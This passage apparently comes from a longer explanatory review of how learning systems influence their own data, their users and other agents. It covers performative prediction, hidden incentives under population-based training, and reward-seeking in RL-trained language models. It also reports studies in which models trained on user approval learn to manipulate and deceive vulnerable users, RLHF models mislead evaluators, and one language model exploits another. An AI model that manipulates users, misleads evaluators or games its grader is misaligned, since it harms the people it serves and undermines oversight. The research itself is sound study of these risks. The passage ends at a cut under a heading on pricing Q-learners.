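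### Performative risk

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be its loss on a case Z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on which model is in use, and define *performative risk* as

PR(θ) = E_θ[ℓ(Z; θ)],

where E_θ is the average over the cases that arise under the intervention of putting model θ into use. The parameters appear twice because the model makes the predictions and also shapes the cases that test them. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. The click predictor in Christiano's puzzle can be stable in this sense, since its estimate of 0.46 for outrage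 matches the clicks that outrage gets after agitating users.

Suppose a program predicts a single number p, and the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1 − 0.4p. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean:

PR(p) = 1 − 0.4p + p².

| Prediction | Variance of the outcome | Error from missing the mean | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
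| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Retraining settles at 0, where the squared error is 1. The outcomes average 0 whatever the program predicts, so 0 is the best prediction for any data already collected. The optimal prediction is 0.2, which is a worse estimate of the mean but makes the outcome vary less. If the outcome varied as much after a prediction of 0.2 as it does after a prediction of 0, the error would be 1.04. The optimal predictor therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the outcome.

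Retraining doesn't always settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, much as a forecast of an empty road might fill it with traffic. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

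Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for some losses, the stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can otherwise be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. These algorithms are useful if the purpose is to make outcomes more predictable. But in the worked case, a designer who wants to forecast outcomes without steering them should prefer the stable prediction of 0, despite its larger error.

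### Self-fulfilling predictions and scoring rules

A stable model can accurately predict outcomes that it helped to bring about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape their data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes, meaning that no test within a set computing budget can tell them apart. A predictor's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it didn't influence the outcomes.

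Suppose that depositors rush to withdraw their money if a published forecast puts a bank's chance of failure at 50% or more. The bank then fails 98% of the time, compared with 10% after any lower forecast. Forecasts of 98% and 10% are therefore both correct if published. The expected squared error is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the higher forecast and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the lower one, so a forecaster who minimises performative risk will publish the 98% forecast and cause the run. Retraining instead stays at whichever of the two forecasts it reaches first.

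Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. This is guaranteed only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin. For one choice of their parameters and one type of toss, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast probability of heads. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% leads to heads only 77% of the time, but its expected error is lower, at 0.183, because the toss has become less uncertain.

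Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. Slightly exaggerating an accurate forecast reduces its accuracy by almost nothing, but it shifts the odds of heads. The forecaster gains from this whenever the rule would give different scores for heads and tails. To rule out the gain at every forecast, the rule would have to give both outcomes the same score, and the forecaster would then have no reason to be accurate.

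For a yes-or-no event, however, a suitable rule can make the exaggeration very small. Let a forecaster who reports a probability p of heads receive e^(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) points after heads and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) after tails, where K is a positive constant. If the true chance is q, the average score is

e^(Kp)(1 + K(q − p)),

which is highest at p = q, so the rule is proper. For the coin above, the best forecast exceeds the resulting chance of heads by only 0.2/K. With K = 10, the forecaster reports 77.5% and heads comes up 75.5% of the time.

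This rule does not prevent the bank run, because the 10% and 98% forecasts are both accurate. An accurate forecast of p scores e^(Kp) on average, so the rule favours 98%. If the forecaster instead reports the bank's chance of *survival*, the same rule favours 90% over 2% and prevents the run. But whoever sets the question must then know in advance which outcome is preferable. A counterfactual oracle avoids this requirement because it is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads.

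### Incentives that a learner does not follow

Retraining and direct optimisation of performative risk can reach different predictions even when they use the same loss. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies which learning algorithms exploit their effect on their own data. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. For example, a crash predictor causes such a shift, and a welcome one, if its warnings prevent crashes. Snow also changes the data for a predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

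Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would show that behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it does show the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In the worked case, the incentive to predict 0.2 is hidden from a program that only retrains.

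The slope of the performative risk in that case is 2p − 0.4. The 2p comes from the prediction's distance from the mean, and the −0.4 from its effect on the variance. Gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the loss, normally holds the data fixed and computes only the 2p. But if a developer runs many predictors in separate copies of the same environment and keeps the one with the smallest measured error, the developer will choose a prediction near 0.2, because the measured errors include the effect on the variance.

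*Population-based training* automates this kind of choice. It trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues call each learner's ordinary training the inner loop and the selection among learners the outer loop.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments simple enough that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both have mean 0, so the intended answer is 0 for each. A prediction above 0.5 for A reduces the variance of B to zero at the next step. If both variances are otherwise 1, predicting 0 for each gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step, while predicting just over 0.5 for A and 0 for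 B lowers it to about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts extra error on A to reduce its error on B.

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
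| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. The training objective counts only the current reward, so the agent passes the test if it defects. It fails if it mostly cooperates, because cooperating increases only later rewards.

Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the same learners with the same loss or reward often failed them, especially when populations were large and the intervals between rounds of selection were short.

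Agents sometimes learned to cooperate even when the outer loop selected among them after every step, so cooperation does not require selection to reward results over a longer period than the inner loop does. For example, five cooperating agents might each play in their own copy of the game, with the outer loop replacing one agent per round. If one agent starts to defect, it earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. The copy also earns 0.5 in its first round, but by then the original earns −0.5. In the following round both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so cooperators begin to replace defectors. Selection favours cooperation because agents that cooperate now have usually cooperated in the previous round too.

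Krueger and colleagues separated the two explanations with further experiments. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps, which led to cooperation only when T was greater than 1. They also ran a Q-learner without an outer loop. It counted only the current reward and explored at random 10% of the time, yet it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Repeated defection gives −0.5 a round and repeated cooperation gives 0, so the learner's average past rewards could make the two actions look about equally good, although defecting always gives 0.5 more in the current round.

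The one-in-three failure rate applies only when the Q-learner is given one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and starts the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Once the failures began, though, they persisted, even in runs of 50,000 steps.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next state, another learner gets the benefit. In the game with five agents, a lone defector would keep moving into copies where someone else had just cooperated, while the agent that took its place would get the lower reward that follows a defection. Selection would then favour defection, as the designers intend.

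In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. However, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with a population of 10 learners and selection after every step. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time under context swapping.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article a user would click, and showed an article in the top position. They designed the simulation so that users became more interested in topics they saw there, and user types that liked their top articles visited more often. The recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by changing users' tastes or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

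Population-based training used 20 recommenders, selected them for accuracy every 10 steps, and ran for 20 trials. It raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the platform. Some drift would occur under any recommender here, and a more accurate one might incidentally cause more, so comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. In that comparison, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy, and caused more only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors could exploit their influence on users.

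Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the platform began with the same users but diverged as the recommenders changed those users, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a poor one in another. This is a serious weakness of context swapping, because the copies diverge most where the recommenders have the most influence.

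Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a very crude model of a platform, and it cannot show how large the effect would be on a real one. But a company's own testing process can also act as an outer loop. If a company trains several recommenders on past clicks, tries each on real users for a month and keeps the one with the best figures, it is also selecting for whatever that recommender did to its users.

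### What reinforcement learning selects

Language models also change their own data when they learn by reinforcement. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and each update changes which answers the model will write next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how this process spreads traits that the reward does not target. If s is an answer's score on some trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, then the average level of the trait changes by

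Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is positive when the update favours answers with the trait. The other term accounts for changes in an answer's own score, Δs, and is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer's text.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. If an update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8, agreement with the hint rises from 50% to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, even though the grading doesn't use the hint.

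Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The estimated covariances closely tracked the change. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that the researchers can estimate its terms from samples. The equation also requires the updated model's probabilities, so it can account for an update only after it has happened.

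Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking, the tendency Højmark and colleagues measured, more likely to emerge.

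A calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each update that rewards a strategy raises its relative weight by 10%, and training has 120 updates. In a single environment, a habit that suits only that environment and a general strategy of seeking reward would both grow about 93,000-fold. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit benefits from only 12 of them and grows about threefold, while reward-seeking still benefits from all 120. A general strategy that began 10,000 times rarer than each local habit would therefore overtake it when there are ten environments, but not when there is one.

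In the toy model behind *Physics of RL*, likewise, reward-seeking can become dominant even when it is very rare at the start, if training is varied enough. This complicates the use of varied training as a standard remedy for learning the wrong goal. Training with coins in varied places stopped the CoinRun agent from simply running to the end of the level. But Højmark and colleagues argue that varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader can score as well in every environment as one that does what its developers want.

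It is uncertain how often real training produces reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Højmark and colleagues found that the grader's influence on o3 grew during one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no measurable increase. The difference might be due to o3 having had more varied training, but neither experiment changed the training to test this.

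## Influence on people's opinions and judgements

In the posts example, the recommender gains by agitating people because, in the invented figures, posts strongly affect opinions and opinions strongly affect clicks. Either effect may be weaker in real people. Researchers have measured the first, the effect of what a system shows people on what they think, in large experiments with social media feeds and chatbots. There is less evidence on whether systems trained on clicks or approval learn to exploit this effect.

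### What changing a feed does

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what consenting users saw. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down some users' feeds. Such posts then made up 36% of what those users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

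Another experiment replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), this cut uncivil content on Facebook by 43% and increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

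In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) offered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users money to stay off the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The effects on polarisation were close to zero.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was run without the platform's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension either moved such posts down the feed or added more of them. The study's 2024 preprint, *Social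 Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees with fewer hostile posts and cooled by 2.48 degrees with more. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American public opinion. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

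*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm on 4,965 users over seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on those views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

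### Why the feed experiments disagree

The asymmetry on X helps explain the null results on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The list of followed accounts is therefore a mediator that stores past influence. Even the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had not. An experiment that removes an algorithm after years of use leaves this list in place, so it can miss most of the algorithm's effect. This explanation is uncertain, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

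The Facebook experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists, among the researchers' possible explanations for the results, that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook ranked. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing a platform for everyone could have different effects from removing it for one person, for example by changing what news outlets cover.

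Differences in content matter too. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. In the reranking experiment on X, which selected people who saw political posts, it made up 32%. About a third of those political posts were hostile, and the extension removed 91% of participants' exposure to the hostile ones. Reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook was a much less targeted change, since most of those posts were not about politics.

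The results also conflict less than they seem to. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, right at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could exclude. If feelings towards the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the 2.11-degree warming is about 0.11 standard deviations, below that limit. The evidence therefore suggests that feeds usually have small effects on political attitudes over weeks or months, but we can infer little from it about effects over years. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments with slanted YouTube recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage, and its results fit this pattern.

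### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots have larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models. In the treatment group, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement with the position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

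The back-and-forth of conversation only partly explains why chatbots changed opinions more than feeds did. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, so the message alone moved people by about 7 points. In both cases, people read an argument for one specific position and then immediately rated that position. A feed contains posts on many subjects, and the experiments on feeds mostly measured broad attitudes that people hold firmly. A chatbot also writes its own arguments, whereas a recommender can only choose from posts by others. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid study.

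Newer models can persuade better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could earn bonuses, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

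Much of this advantage came from how much the models could write. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since trained against it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour, in experiments that included signing real petitions.

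What people know about a chatbot changes how much it influences them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to the same persuasive chatbot, based on GPT-5.6 Terra, with different disclosures about it. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. The chatbot received no information about the disclosure, so it could not have changed its arguments in response.

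### Whether recommenders exploit this influence

Early studies of whether recommenders learn to exploit their influence on opinions used simulated users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses causal influence diagrams to describe a recommender that learns to change users' preferences to increase its reward. In the paper's simulation, a standard Q-learner learned to do this with media recommendations. The paper also argues that remedies for similar kinds of tampering do not work against this one.

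*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating, before a recommender goes into use, how it would change people's preferences. The method learns from data how preferences respond to recommendations. It then penalises the recommender for causing shifts that differ from those the designers consider safe. In simulation, penalised recommenders caused shifts much closer to the safe ones than unpenalised recommenders did. Applying the method to real people requires a model of how their preferences determine their clicks, and nobody can check that model against preferences directly.

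In these simulations, as in the one Krueger and colleagues used to test population-based training, the programmers decided that recommendations would change preferences. The simulations therefore show that a learning algorithm can find such a path when it exists, but not how much a real platform would gain from using it.

Evidence from real platforms shows that ranking for engagement promotes hostility. Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostility towards the other side by 0.24 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The posts the ranking selected also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

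This could happen even if hostile readers were no more engaged than anyone else. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that promotes political posts because they are engaging would then spread hostility as a by-product. Their reranking changed how people felt but had no significant effect on engagement.

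However, that null result is weak evidence. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a considerable increase. It also lasted only one week, so it could not detect whether people who become more hostile use the platform more in later months. It is still unclear whether real recommenders gain from making people hostile.

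### Training language models to persuade

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by rewarding a change in opinion directly. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, a program that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

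This experiment tested the optimised system on real people, unlike the recommender simulations. As a side effect, choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, although the reward model was trained only to predict changes of opinion.

The inaccuracy does not seem to have persuaded people. A model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of the path from claims to belief. If so, a designer could require accuracy without losing much persuasive power, but accurate models could still change people's minds.

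Giving models each user's initial views, their reasons and in some cases their demographics raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. However, the effect can be large for a few people even when the average is small, and models can learn to identify those people during training.

### Training on approval

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and developers can use these ratings as a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) simulated this by training models with reinforcement learning on feedback from artificial users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

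Suppose that vulnerable users approve of 90% of manipulative replies and 50% of honest ones, while other users approve of 10% of manipulative replies and 60% of honest ones. A model trained on these ratings would get the most approval by manipulating vulnerable users and being honest with everyone else.

| Policy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
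|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 50% | 60% | 59.8% |
| Manipulate everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Targeting raises overall approval by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched only the average would see almost no change. But the gain is 40 points in conversations with vulnerable users, and a model that can recognise those conversations can learn to handle them differently. A gain in one such context is enough for an instrumental control incentive to exist. Testing can easily miss this different handling, because an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

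*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. The models learned to convince paid evaluators that wrong answers were right. To check that rewarding human approval caused this, the researchers also trained models to be correct. Question-answering models earned a reward only for the right answer, and programming models only if their code passed every test.

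Under this reward, correctness rose while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. For the question-answering task, the researchers attribute the weak approval to poor explanations. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model was not rewarded for explaining it convincingly, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Removing the evaluator's opinion from the objective therefore removed the incentive to explain along with the incentive to mislead. Developers can remove that opinion only where they can check answers without relying on a person's judgement.

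Both approval experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old. They show what a model can learn from approval, but not how often current systems manipulate people. The closest recent evidence is the work by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3, in which later snapshots of the model paid more attention to what the grader would reward. That grader was automated, though, and the experiment did not test whether the model would try to change a person's mind.

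### Whose preferences count

Manipulation is harder to prevent when a system can change what people want, because designers who reward it for giving people what they want must also decide which wants count. Carroll and colleagues formalise this problem as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions change the state of the world and one fixed function gives the reward for each change. The dynamic-reward version has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, and the agent's actions can change θ. The same event can then be good according to the person's preferences in January but bad according to those they have in June.

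Suppose a system shows a user either a calm feed or an outrage feed for three weeks. The user begins moderate, stays moderate with the calm feed, and becomes agitated after one week of outrage. While moderate, the user gives a calm week a rating of 5 and an outrage week a rating of 2, but once agitated, the user would rate them 3 and 9.

If the system adds up the ratings the user gives each week, calm scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and outrage scores 2 + 9 + 9 = 20, so outrage scores higher. If it rates all three weeks by the user's original preferences, calm still scores 15 but outrage scores only 6. If it rates them by the preferences the user ends up with, outrage scores 27. The table compares these standards with several others.

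| Whose preferences count | Feed chosen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Outrage | Rewards turning people into those who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Outrage | The system can create its own judge |
| The user's at the start | Calm | Blocks growth, and preserves any bad preferences the user began with |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Calm | Nobody can observe them, and other influences may have been just as bad |
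| The user's at each moment, if they stay close to what they would have been without the system | Calm | Someone must decide how much change to allow |
| The user's now, counting only the coming week | Calm | Ignores slow benefits, and opinions may still change as a by-product |
| All the preferences the user might have, which must agree on any change | Whichever feed is already in place | Prevents nearly all useful action |
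| Those that the designers consider best | Depends on the designers | Gives the designers authority over what the user should want |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each can either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The 2022 simulations defined safe shifts using two such standards, one based on users' initial preferences and the other on the preferences they would develop under random recommendations. Path-specific training is meant to avoid the need to choose a standard by not counting effects that pass through preferences.

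The example also shows that ratings alone cannot determine whether a change in someone's opinions is acceptable. Piano lessons could produce the same ratings as the outrage feed. A beginner rates a week of lessons 2 and a week without them 5, but becomes keen after the first week and would then rate them 9 and 3. Any standard that uses only the ratings and how they change must therefore treat the two cases alike. Most people would welcome the change from piano lessons and object to the change from the outrage feed. Their reasons depend on facts the ratings leave out, such as whether the user knew about the change in advance and agreed to it.

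## Influence on other learning agents

A system can also change other programs that learn from what it does. For example, a shop's pricing software sets only the shop's own price, but if a rival's software adjusts to that price, the shop's choice affects the rival's next price. The shop may gain by taking this effect into account when it sets its price.

### Steering the next learning step

In an invented example, two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price in dollars and q is the other shop's. If each charges the most profitable price given what the other charges, both settle at $4 and earn $32, which is the competitive outcome. A single owner of both shops would charge $6 in each and earn $36 from each.

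A *naive learner* treats the other shop's price as fixed and moves its own price in whichever direction raises its profit. The slope of shop 2's profit is 12 − 4p₂ + p₁, which is zero when both charge $4. If shop 1 raises its price to $5, the slope becomes 1 and shop 2 raises its price too. Shop 1 benefits because it sells one more unit for every dollar shop 2 adds to its price.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner, LOLA, that takes this response into account. Deliberately steering what another agent learns is known as *opponent shaping*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive agent 1 tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the opponent's next learning step. If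 the opponent is naive, that step is Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is its size. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

Substituting the opponent's step, and differentiating with respect to θ₁ while holding ∇₂V₁ fixed, gives the direction in which the LOLA agent moves:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the same as the naive learner's. The added term multiplies how much a change in the opponent's parameters affects agent 1's return by how much a change in agent 1's parameters affects the opponent's learning step.

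When both shops charge $4, the naive term is zero. Raising shop 2's price by $1 would increase shop 1's profit by $4, and raising shop 1's price by $1 would increase shop 2's slope by 1. With η = 0.25, the added term is 0.25 × 4 × 1 = 1, so shop 1 raises its price. It settles at about $4.29, and shop 2, which is still naive, follows to $4.07. Shop 1 then earns $32.14 and shop 2 earns $33.15, so shop 2 gains more from the change. Shop 1 is far from controlling shop 2's price, which moves by only 25 cents for each dollar that shop 1 moves its own.

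If both shops use LOLA, they settle at about $4.36 and earn $33.32 each. At every step after that, each predicts that the other will cut its price by 27 cents, but neither does. As *COLA* (2022) points out, the predictions are wrong because a LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive and overlooks that the opponent may be shaping it in return.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's reward in the current round by 1, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Both agents remember the previous round, and a reward counts 0.96 times as much for each round it is delayed.

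Suppose that agent 1 is more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated than after it has defected, and call the difference in probability k. By cooperating, agent 2 loses a point now and gains 0.96 × 2k in the next round, so it benefits if k is above about 0.52. A naive agent 1 takes agent 2's strategy as given, so it ignores how k affects what agent 2 learns. A LOLA agent takes this effect into account, so it has a reason to make its cooperation conditional on agent 2's.

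Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive agents. Their average reward per round was −1.06, against −1.98. A separate comparison included mixed pairs:

| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
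| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent therefore does better by switching to LOLA whatever its partner uses, and its partner gains too. These agents could read their opponents' exact parameters, which real competitors would hide. In a harder game, where agents collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the opponent's strategy from its behaviour.

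### Language models that shape each other

An agent can shape an opponent without access to its parameters. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models (Gemma 2 2B) on repeated games. In each pair, a naive model updated after every 20 rounds. The other model, the shaper, was given a running tally of past outcomes and updated only after the naive model had updated five times. Each of the shaper's updates aimed to increase its total reward over that whole period. Its training therefore rewarded moves that changed what the naive model learned, much as a slow outer loop can reward a recommender for changing its users.

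In this prisoner's dilemma, two naive models ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, so the opponent kept cooperating even though it would have earned more by defecting. During training, the shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. A longer memory alone did not produce this result.

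Shaping also helped both sides when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to take the same risk, pairs of naive models averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent each earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and games with two moves and no conversation, so it is uncertain how easily a large model could shape another in ordinary use. But the exploited model was vulnerable because it kept learning from its opponent's behaviour, and a larger model that did the same might be too.

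### Q-learners that set prices

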